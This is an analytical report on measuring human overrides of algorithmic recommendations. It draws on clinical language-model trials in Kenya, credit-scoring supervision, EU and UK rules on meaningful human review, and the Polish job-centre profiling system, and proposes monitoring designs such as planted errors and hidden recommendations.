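The group with the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues may have made physicians check the advice more carefully. But the colours also supplied new information, so physicians could have improved by deferring to the other three models instead. The trial had no group working without AI, and neither did *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which compared flawed advice with error-free advice.

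Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians with and without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, those with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those using only conventional resources had a median of 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Physicians with access to the model evidently did not make full use of it, so a low rate of agreement with it in this trial would have been a sign of missed opportunities more than of good judgement.

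These trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised studies of language-model advice have done the same. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same facts. The doctor can't examine the patient or ask another question, so has little chance to contribute the kind of extra information that physicians had in the bleeding study.

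### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language-model adviser called AI Consult on real patients. The tool reads the medical record as the clinician fills it in and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

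*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the rest, it ran the tool in "shadow mode", recording the warnings without showing them. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red. This share started at 35 to 40 percent in both groups. It later fell to 20 percent among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40 percent in the shadow group, whose warnings were hidden. Showing the warnings thus roughly halved the share of visits left in red. Among clinicians who saw them, 80 percent of visits ended without a red warning, but 60 percent would have ended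 that way with the warnings hidden. Without the shadow group, Penda might have credited the tool with all 80 percent.

That decline shows that the warnings influenced clinicians, but not that care improved. Penda coached clinicians to act on the warnings and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to clear red warnings even if they disagreed. They could sometimes clear a warning by adding a missing detail to the notes.

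Korom and colleagues therefore also asked 108 outside physicians to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

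The ratings also covered visits without warnings, which an alert log leaves out. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits whose final treatment response was red, 54 percent of those with yellow and 34 percent of those with green. The colours were therefore informative about treatment, but they misclassified about a third of both the red and the green visits when judged by whether the physicians found a serious error. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30 percent whatever the colour, so following the tool's advice on tests would not have indicated good judgement.

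Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer warnings over time. The share of their visits that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group. Such learning can raise an override rate. Suppose a clinician gets 100 warnings a month, accepts 60 and overrides 40. If the clinician learns to avoid 50 of the mistakes behind the accepted warnings, 50 warnings remain. The override rate doubles from 40 to 80 percent, although the clinician still overrides 40 warnings and makes fewer mistakes.

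*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95 percent interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, which means no effect.

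The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible. An expert panel found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool. The similar results for patients matter because better records may reflect better care, better note-taking or both.

Agweyu and colleagues also examined 1,000 red warnings. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5 percent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 percent and did not follow it in 23.2 percent. The agreement rate is 77 percent if partly following the advice counts as agreement and 20 percent if it does not. A hospital that reports one agreement rate for a language-model adviser should therefore state how it defined agreement.

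### Reviewers who know what the clinician decided

The panel that examined those warnings rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It considered only 28 percent of the clinicians' responses justified, which left 716 unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed it fully or in part.

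The panel had to see both the advice and the clinician's decision to judge whether the decision followed from the advice. This may have made the panel harsher, because a reviewer who has just read sensible advice may regard any departure from it as a mistake, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Advice can also be safe without being necessary, as when a tool suggests one more test for a patient who is clearly recovering. For the main outcome, however, the panel saw neither the tool's output nor which group the clinician was in.

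Knowing the decision can also make reviewers more lenient. In the studies of medication alerts, reviewers often started from the prescriber's stated reason and looked for evidence to support it. A reviewer who reads "will monitor" may accept an override that would have looked reckless without the explanation. Cho and colleagues' reviewers may instead have been stricter, because they knew some cases came from frequent overriders, although they didn't know any individual prescriber's rate.

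High agreement between reviewers doesn't remove these biases, because both reviewers see the same decision and apply the same rules. In Korom and colleagues' study, the outside physicians used a less specific rating scale and agreed only weakly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so the noise in their ratings is more likely to have hidden part of the tool's effect than to have created a false one.

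A hospital can reduce the bias by showing reviewers each case as it stood just before the alert, without the alert or the clinician's decision, and asking what they would do. It can then compare their answers with what the clinician did. The sample should mix overridden alerts, accepted alerts and orders that triggered no alert, so that reviewers can't guess the decision just because a case was included. Reviewers may still need to see the clinician's reason, since it may mention something the chart leaves out, but they should record their first judgement before reading it.

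Reviews that begin with a bad outcome need care. Korom and colleagues describe a young adult with chest pain who died after a visit at which the tool, running in shadow mode, had produced several red warnings. They judged that the warnings might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them. But 45 to 50 percent of visits in that group began with a red warning, so a reviewer would find a red warning in nearly half of bad outcomes even if the warnings were unrelated to them. The content of the warnings, which called for a closer examination of the patient's heart and lungs, is better evidence here than their colour.

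## Reading override rates in credit scoring

A lender normally has a score and a decision for every application, so it can count how often its officers go against recommendations to approve as well as recommendations to decline. A hospital's alert log covers only the orders that the software flagged. US supervisors have told banks to track overrides since at least 1997. These supervisors mostly worry that officers override scores too often, whereas the EU's Court of Justice, in its SCHUFA judgment, was concerned with lenders that rely on scores too heavily.

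### High-side and low-side overrides

A higher credit score usually means a lower risk of default. The lender picks a cut-off score and normally approves applicants who reach it and declines the rest. A *high-side override* is a decision to decline an applicant who reached the cut-off, and a *low-side override* is a decision to approve one who did not.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the US. The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for its examiners, divides each kind of override by the number of applicants on the same side of the cut-off:

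$$\text{high-side rate} = \frac{\text{declined at or above the cut-off}}{\text{all applicants at or above it}} \qquad \text{low-side rate} = \frac{\text{approved below the cut-off}}{\text{all applicants below it}}$$

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications with these results:

| | Approved | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the cut-off | 8,910 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Below the cut-off | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
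| Total | 9,210 | 790 | 10,000 |

The officers made 390 overrides, so the overall override rate is 3.9 percent, and kappa is 0.76. They nearly always followed the score above the cut-off, where the high-side rate is 1 percent, but they reversed 30 percent of the recommendations to decline (the low-side rate). The overall rate is low because nine in ten applicants are above the cut-off. An auditor who saw only the overall rate and kappa would probably conclude that the officers nearly always follow the score, and would miss how often they reverse recommendations to decline.

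Using the wrong denominator can also hide how officers respond to low scores. The 300 low-side approvals are 3 percent of all applicants and 3.3 percent of approved loans. The share of approved loans is useful for measuring how much of the lender's business consists of exceptions, but it doesn't show how officers treat applicants who score below the cutoff.

As with the bleeding score, the rates also depend on the cut-off. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants below the cut-off missed it narrowly, and officers approved 260 of those 400 and 40 of the other 600. If the lender lowers the cut-off to include those 400, the low-side rate drops from 30 to 6.7 percent. The high-side rate rises from 1 to 2.4 percent, because the 140 narrow misses whom officers declined now count as high-side overrides. The overall rate falls from 3.9 to 2.7 percent. A manager under pressure to reduce exceptions could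 therefore lower the overall rate by moving the cut-off, even if officers made all the same decisions.

### Applications that no officer decided

Many lenders let software decide the clearest cases. The OCC describes systems that sort applications into automatic approvals, automatic declines, recommended approvals and recommended declines. Staff usually see only the recommendations, and most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic.

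An automatic decision always matches the system's output, so counting it as agreement makes officers look more deferential than they are. Suppose software automatically approved 8,000 of the 9,000 applicants above the cut-off and declined 500 of the 1,000 below it. The officers then decided only the other 1,500 applications, which included all 390 overrides.

| | All 10,000 applications | The 1,500 that officers decided |
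|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | 3.9% | 26% |
| High-side rate | 1% | 9% |
| Low-side rate | 30% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The figures for all applications show how closely the lender's whole process follows the score. An auditor who wants to know whether officers exercise judgement needs the figures for the 1,500 applications. These are also more borderline than the rest, so officers would disagree with the score more often on them even if they never saw it.

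### Why officers override

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, sorts overrides by their reason. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of its examination manual for credit card lending, describes three common types:

- *Informational overrides* happen when the lender learns something that the scoring process did not include, such as a new job.
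- *Policy overrides* happen when management has made a special rule for certain applications, such as approving long-standing customers.
- *Intuitional overrides* happen when someone relies on judgement instead of the scoring model.

A policy override counts as a divergence from the score, even though the officer may have had no choice. If 200 of the 300 low-side approvals followed a rule about long-standing customers, officers used their own judgement in only 100. The 30 percent low-side rate would then greatly overstate their individual discretion.

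Informational overrides are the most likely to add information, because the officer can name a fact that the model lacked. An intuitional override might reflect experience that the officer can't put into words, or it might reflect prejudice or a passing mood. Retesting officers on the same applications could identify passing moods, and data on loan defaults could help distinguish experience from prejudice.

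Officers may not record their real reasons for an override. An officer who knows that managers question intuitional overrides may select "new information" as the reason. A lender can make this harder by requiring officers to attach the evidence, such as a letter from an employer, and checking a sample of it.

### Why supervisors distrust frequent overrides

Frequent overrides may mean the model is bad. If a model ignores something important about borrowers, experienced officers will keep rejecting its recommendations. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Input and Output Overrides* requires banks to limit how often and how far staff override a model. Banks must recalibrate or replace any model that staff override frequently and materially, and developers must investigate whether weaknesses in the model caused the overrides.

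Overrides can also weaken the lender's control over its risks. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off. A lender chooses its cut-off to keep losses acceptable, and low-side approvals add borrowers whose scores indicate more risk than the cut-off allows. If low-side loans make up 3.3 percent of a lender's loans, and 12 percent of them default compared with 3 percent of loans above the cut-off, they account for 12 percent of the lender's defaults.

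The FDIC also warns that overrides can undermine checks of the model's accuracy. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants below the cut-off, 25 percent of whom would default if all were approved. Officers approve 300 of them, and only 12 percent of those default. An analyst who can study only those 300 loans may conclude that the score greatly overstates the risk below the cut-off. If the lender therefore approved the other 700, about 31 percent of them would default.

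A high override rate doesn't show whether the model or the officers need correcting. The lender should fix a bad model that officers override for good reasons, but replacing a good model that they override for bad reasons would reward them for ignoring it. The UAE's rule could lead a bank to replace a good model unless the bank takes the required investigation seriously. The FDIC instead advises caution about overrides when the scoring system predicts losses well and reflects the risks that management wants to take.

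Fair lending is another concern, because officers may make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants below the cut-off belong to one ethnic group and 200 to another. If officers approve 280 of the first group and 20 of the second, the low-side override rates are 35 and 10 percent, but the lender can't see this gap from the overall rate of 30 percent. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, since one group may have scored closer to the cut-off or supplied more evidence, but it is a good reason to compare the files.

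The OCC's handbook tells examiners to check whether lenders have controls for fair-lending risk in manual reviews. According to regreport.info's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025), the FDIC now considers only evidence of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. It no longer considers disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Override records are still relevant to disparate treatment because they can show that officers made exceptions for applicants from one group but not for similar applicants from another.

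Too few exceptions can also worry the FDIC, because the bank's lending policy may be so general that hardly any loan breaches it. The agency does not treat the low number as a sign of rubber-stamping. It also accepts that override rates may rise for a while after a bank adopts a new scoring system, until staff have reason to trust it.

### Current US guidance and the 10 percent figure

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin to national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems OCC examiners had found. The OCC treated them as a sign that banks were using their models inconsistently. It also told bank managers to review reports on how overrides performed.

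On 17 April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that bulletin and its appendix, along with the main guidance on model risk from 2011. The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance in their place. The list of withdrawn documents does not include the OCC's retail lending handbook, which defines the high-side and low-side rates.

The new text, published by the Federal Reserve as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't mention overrides. It advises banks to compare models' outputs with actual outcomes and to investigate persistent errors, which would include many that lead officers to override a model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The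 guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that advised loan officers.

The 10 percent limit on overrides that people in the industry often cite appears to be informal. The OCC defines the two rates but sets no limit for either, the FDIC warns about high volumes in its chapters without defining "high", and the 2026 guidance has no figure. In *SR 11-7 Compliance*, a page on managing overrides, the vendor Anaptyss gives the example of an alert when overrides exceed 5 percent of decisions in a quarter.

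A limit on the overall override rate would be a poor control. In the example portfolio, officers could approve every applicant, including all 1,000 below the cut-off, and the override rate would be 10 percent even though the cut-off had no effect. Under a 5 percent limit, officers who kept declining 90 applicants above the cut-off could still approve 41 percent of those below it. Separate limits on approvals below the cut-off and declines above it would prevent this, but they would still depend on where the lender set the cut-off.

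### An experiment with adjustable credit lines

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The lenders were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. They used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network predicts whether each customer will pay late and recommends how much credit to extend.

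Costello and colleagues randomly gave half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other companies used the platform without the slider but could still lend more or less than the model recommended. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with the model's.

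Lenders with the slider increased their deviation from the recommended credit lines by 18 percent more than the control group did. This figure measures the size of their deviations, not the share of recommendations they overrode, so it can't be compared with an override rate. Part of the increase may have come from the instructions, which invited lenders to make changes.

The lenders' average increase to a credit line was much larger than their average cut, but their total lending did not grow. A lender might offset one increase of $50,000 with five cuts of $10,000. An auditor who only counted overrides would think this lender was cautious, because five of the six were cuts, even though its largest override gave a customer more credit than the model recommended. Where loan sizes vary, auditors should therefore report the amount of money involved as well as the number of overrides.

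Costello and colleagues judged the results by the later payment records and credit scores of each lender's customers, weighted by how much the lender lent to each. Suppose a supplier lends $50,000 each to a customer that pays 90 percent of its bills on time and one that pays 60 percent on time. The weighted average is 75 percent. Moving $20,000 of credit to the better payer raises it to 81 percent, although neither customer has changed. Because the researchers assigned the slider at random, they could compare these averages between the two groups without knowing how each customer would have fared under a different credit line.

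The lenders with the slider did better on both measures. But the improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, which were private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. For other private firms and for public companies, the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that lenders used soft information, such as what they had learned from dealing with a customer, and that it helped most when the model had little data.

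Incentives seem to explain more of the results for customers that several suppliers were competing for. Lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks among these customers than the control group did, but their future sales orders grew more. An auditor who looked only at late payments would count these adjustments as mistakes. The suppliers may have been willing to accept some late payments to win business, which the model did not take into account. This was worthwhile only if the profit from the extra orders exceeded the cost of the added risk.

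Costello and colleagues caution that they could not observe individual lenders' incentives, so they can't fully separate the roles of private information and competition in lenders' decisions. The experiment was also short, and suppliers have reasons to extend credit that banks don't. Costello served on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

Costello and colleagues describe earlier research on discretion in lending as mixed, contrasting two studies. Degryse and colleagues found that discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could. Puri, Rocholl and Steffen found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans. Equal performance can also be a success for the loan officers, however. If the discretionary loans went to people with worse scores, and the scores were accurate, the officers must have picked unusually good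 risks from that group.

### What defaults can test

The lender in the example can observe how its 300 low-side loans turn out. Suppose its cut-off corresponds to a 15 percent risk of default, the break-even rate if, as before, a default loses $1,700 and a repaid loan earns $300. The model predicted that 57 of the 300 borrowers (19 percent) would default, but only 36 (12 percent) did. The lender can compare that 12 percent with several benchmarks, depending on what it wants to know.

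| Benchmark | Default rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers above the cut-off | 3% | Are low-side loans riskier than ordinary ones? |
| Break-even rate | 15% | Do the low-side loans make money? |
| The model's prediction for the same 300 borrowers | 19% | Did officers pick better risks than the score implied? |

Comparing the default rates of low-side and ordinary loans is a poor test of officers' judgement, although it is the most obvious check and the FDIC expects banks to have procedures for it. Low-side borrowers scored below the cutoff and should default more often if the score works at all, so a default rate four times as high as usual does not mean that the officers chose badly.

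The other two comparisons are more useful. The 95 percent interval for the default rate runs from about 9 to 16 percent, so the borrowers were clearly safer than the model predicted. The loans earned the lender $18,000, but the interval includes the break-even rate, so this profit could be due to chance.

The lower default rate also doesn't prove that the officers had extra information. The model may overestimate the risk of everyone near the cut-off. The lender can check this by looking at borrowers just above the cut-off, most of whom it approved. If they also defaulted less often than predicted, the model probably does overestimate risk in that range. Officers may also have approved low-scoring applicants on safer terms, such as a smaller loan or a guarantor, and those terms may have prevented defaults that the model would otherwise have predicted correctly.

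The age of the loans can also distort the comparison. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind within 24 months, so people who borrowed last quarter have had little time to fall behind. The lender should compare low-side loans with ordinary loans made in the same months.

A lender also needs to keep the override label on each loan for as long as it tracks the loan. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2008) requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately, and the FDIC warns that dropping or changing the labels can spoil the results. If a lender removed the label whenever a borrower's score recovered, the loans still labeled as low-side overrides would look worse than the full group that officers had approved.

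The 90 high-side refusals are much harder to judge because the lender doesn't know whether those applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem). Refusing them saved money if at least 14 of the 90 would have defaulted. If the officers had refused applicants above the cut-off at random, only about 3 of the 90 would have defaulted, so to save money they had to pick applicants about five times as likely to default as the average in that group. They may have done so, since the FDIC says that high-side overrides generally follow the discovery of damaging information.

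Some lenders use *reject inference* to estimate how well declined applicants would have repaid. The FDIC says developers use it because lending to people a bank would otherwise refuse, just to improve a model, would be too costly and might do harm. The estimates depend on assumptions about how declined applicants differ from approved ones. Credit records may show how some of the 90 repaid other lenders, but people who found a loan elsewhere may have been safer borrowers than those who did not.

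Defaults can also influence officers' decisions, because a bad low-side approval eventually appears in the records under an officer's name, while a bad high-side refusal is never discovered. Officers whose managers judge them on defaults therefore have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants, even when lending would be profitable. Officers who earn commission on each loan have the opposite incentive, and could produce a 30 percent low-side rate and a 1 percent high-side rate without any soft information. A lender that suspects this could check whether low-side approvals rise just before a sales deadline, when officers have more reason to approve loans but probably know no more about the applicants.

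## Using override rates as evidence of meaningful human review

A European lender that refuses someone a loan may have to show that a person, and not just its scoring software, made the decision. Override rates are limited evidence of this. An officer who rejects some recommendations can't be accepting all of them automatically, but some applicants' files may still have gone unread. A very low override rate also doesn't prove that the officer was careless.

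### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorises them and protects the people affected. The restriction doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved, so organisations have a reason to claim that someone is. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes European guidelines under which organisations can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement".

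The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that gives lenders scores predicting whether consumers will repay. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to a parliamentary document from the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, a decision can count as automated even when a person makes the final choice, if that choice depends mainly on the score.

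The Court set no percentage above which a bank relies too strongly on scores. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases, so the banks' low-side override rate was close to zero. This finding alone can't show how much the scores affected decisions, because bank staff might have refused most of the same people without them.

Suppose two lenders each refuse 980 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, so both have an override rate of 2 percent. Without the scores, officers would have refused 970 of these applicants at the first lender and 600 at the second. The scores therefore account for at least 10 refusals at the first lender and at least 380 at the second. The second lender relies much more on the scores, but an auditor could learn this only by finding out how its officers decide without them.

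The Court's ruling of 27 February 2025 concerned what people can learn about the logic behind automated decisions, and did not set a minimum for human involvement. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

### What regulators ask for

In its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes counting how often reviewers reject an algorithm's output as a simple "starting point for further investigation". It also suggests planting misleading data or outputs, and having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. If an algorithm selects people for investigation, the organisation can add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. These additions would supply the unflagged cases that a hospital's alert log leaves out.

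In July 2025, the authority announced the final version of its guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance still includes override rates among the measures to monitor.

The authority soon applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The tax administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of them. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority replied that the tax administration must assess whether that intervention is meaningful. Employees need access to all relevant information, enough training to make the decision, and the ability to go against the algorithm. Time pressure or a confusing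 system could make the decision solely automated even if an employee took part.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends a similar mix of measures. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes override frequency, error detection, planted anomalies and periodic tests without the system, and suggests recording how often reviewers disagree with one another. The EDPS intends the checklist for self-assessment, so completing it would not prove that an institution complies with the law.

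In the UK, a 2025 law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, explains this test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which was still a draft in July 2026. Under the draft, reviewers should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider each person's relevant data before the decision takes effect. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

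None of these criteria requires the reviewer to disagree. In the ICO's example, a manager who reviews records from an automated clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved, even though the manager acted on what the system had flagged. Conversely, a 20 percent override rate does not show that anyone considered a particular applicant's file.

### An average that hides the lowest scorers

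In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO found that candidates in the same recruitment process can receive very different amounts of human attention. Most employers it engaged with thought their automated tools only supported decisions, but hiring managers with many applications often seemed unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the manager makes them.

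The table gives invented figures for such a process, in which the tool recommends advancing green candidates and rejecting the others.

| Rating | Candidates | Overrides | Override rate | Candidates whose answers the manager opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 90 | 45% | 200 |
| Amber | 300 | 60 | 20% | 150 |
| Red | 500 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 360 |

The overall rate of 15 percent suggests an active reviewer, but the manager rejected 640 candidates without opening their answers.

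An accurate tool might give red ratings only to unsuitable people, so the zero in the red row doesn't prove neglect by itself. The record of which answers the manager opened is more direct evidence, although a manager can open an answer without reading it. The employer could also ask another recruiter to judge 100 randomly chosen red candidates without seeing their ratings. If the recruiter would advance 6 of them, a manager with similar standards who read all 500 should have advanced about 30. Because the sample is small, the expected number could plausibly be from about a dozen to 60, but zero would still be hard to explain.

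The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires. An employer that reviews only high scorers would therefore need to provide those safeguards for everyone else.

### The Polish job centres

In Poland, staff rarely changed an algorithm's decisions, even though many job centres disliked the algorithm. From 2014, this scoring system sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2 percent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, most resources went to people in the second profile, while job centres could offer little to those in the third.

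Clerks had the final say over each person's profile, but early statistics suggested that they changed the computer's choice in just under 1 in 100 cases.

That rate is implausibly low for clerks who made up their own minds. Clerks who never saw the computer's choice would sometimes differ from it just because people judge the same case differently on different occasions. They could differ from it in less than 1 percent of cases only if they contradicted themselves in less than 2 percent. The pathologists described earlier changed 8 percent of their diagnoses even for invasive cancers. The assigned profiles therefore almost certainly influenced the clerks, unless many of their disagreements went unrecorded.

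The low override rate did not reflect confidence in the system. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent said the system should change. A centre could hold these views and still think most individual profiles were correct, but it would be odd for clerks to find almost none worth correcting.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a handbook telling staff that the system recorded every correction. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to "explain themselves".

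Some disagreement also never appeared in the statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. For example, during the interview, clerks had to choose one of 22 options to describe a jobseeker's main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have tried a different option, and the records would then have shown agreement with the computer.

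In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw the algorithm. The override rate combines all these influences, so it can't show how willing the clerks were to disagree. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners and auditors and a constitutional ruling that parliament should have specified in law what data the system used.

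### Minimum override rates

A minimum override rate might have helped the Polish clerks. If the ministry had expected them to change at least 3 percent of profiles, a clerk who changed one would have had less need to justify the change. The ministry could also easily check whether offices met the minimum, and so identify those that accept every recommendation without looking at it.

Reviewers can meet a minimum override rate by overriding at random. Suppose a predictor is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and a careful reviewer overrides 10 recommendations and is right about 8 of them. The reviewer's decisions are 98.6 percent accurate. If the institution then requires a 5 percent override rate and the reviewer overrides another 40 cases at random, nearly all of those overrides will be mistakes, and accuracy will fall to about 94.7 percent.

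Even a perfect reviewer would do damage under this rule. If the predictor is wrong in a share $e$ of yes-or-no cases and reviewers must override a larger share $q$, their accuracy can be no higher than

$$1-(q-e)$$

Accuracy here is 97 percent, which is worse than the predictor's 98 percent. The extra mistakes could mean that people are refused loans or benefits they were entitled to.

Reviewers can also choose overrides that take little effort. The manager in the recruitment example would easily meet a 10 percent minimum while ignoring nearly all the red candidates. A separate minimum for red candidates could be just as ineffective, because the manager could advance a few without reading their answers.

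A minimum override rate would also make it harder to recognise a bad system. The EDPS considers a system deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and says institutions should not put it into production until they have dealt with the risks. If reviewers have to override a minimum share of recommendations, a sound system and a deficient one may have similar override rates.

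A very low override rate is worth investigating, but the right response depends on the cause. If the predictor is accurate, the institution may not need to change anything. If reviewers defer too readily, they may need more time, better training or a chance to form a judgement before seeing the output. If they fear punishment for overriding, training will do little good while the threat remains.

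### A monitoring report

An institution can distinguish these causes by testing the same reviewers in several ways. Suppose a lender's three officers each decide 1,000 ordinary applications with the predictor's recommendation on screen. Each overrides 20 of 200 recommendations to refuse and 10 of 800 recommendations to grant, so their override rates are identical.

The lender also withholds the recommendation from each officer on 200 randomly chosen applications. On another 200, it shows the recommendation but doesn't require a written justification for overriding it. Each officer reads 100 applications twice without the recommendation and handles 40 with planted errors.

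| Measure | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate on ordinary applications | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Override rate with no justification required | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| Divergence when the recommendation is hidden | 4% | 14% | 14% |
| Self-disagreement rate | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| Planted errors caught | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Officer A makes much the same decisions with or without the recommendation and catches most planted errors. A's low override rate therefore probably reflects real agreement with the predictor, although A and the predictor may make some of the same mistakes.

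Officer B diverges from the recommendation much less when it is visible. When B can't see it, at least 8 of the 14 points of divergence come from B's own inconsistency, so following the predictor may improve B's ordinary decisions. But B catches few planted errors, so the lender shouldn't rely on B to notice when the predictor is wrong.

Officer C is more consistent. Noise explains at most 5 of C's 14 points, so C has stable disagreements with the predictor but rarely acts on them when an override requires a justification. C may fear the consequences or want to avoid the paperwork. The lender should find out which, and check whether the extra overrides C makes when no justification is required are right, before it drops the requirement for everyone.

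The planted-error results are precise enough to distinguish officer A from officer B, since the 95 percent intervals for their catch rates are about 65 to 90 percent for A and 12 to 37 percent for B. Loan outcomes take longer to become informative, because each officer granted only 20 loans that the algorithm had recommended refusing. The lender should therefore combine data from several officers and periods before judging whether overrides help.

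The report should also give counts for each recommendation and score band, along with the number of files officers opened, so that readers can see other patterns.

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| No overrides in one score band, and few files opened | Many people in that band received no meaningful review |
| Very different override rates among officers with randomly assigned cases | An applicant's result depends on which officer decides |
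| Frequent overrides that outcomes mostly support | The predictor is missing something and needs repair |
| Frequent overrides that outcomes mostly contradict | Officers need better guidance or less discretion |
| Fewer planted errors caught on busy days | Officers need more time per case |

Monitoring can itself discourage overrides, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns. An officer who knows that a supervisor sees every correction is in much the same position as the Polish clerks. The authority says that reviewers should not be punished for mistakes, but that organisations should still be able to assess the quality of their work. The lender could tell officers in advance that it plants errors, give them their own results privately, and show managers only team totals.

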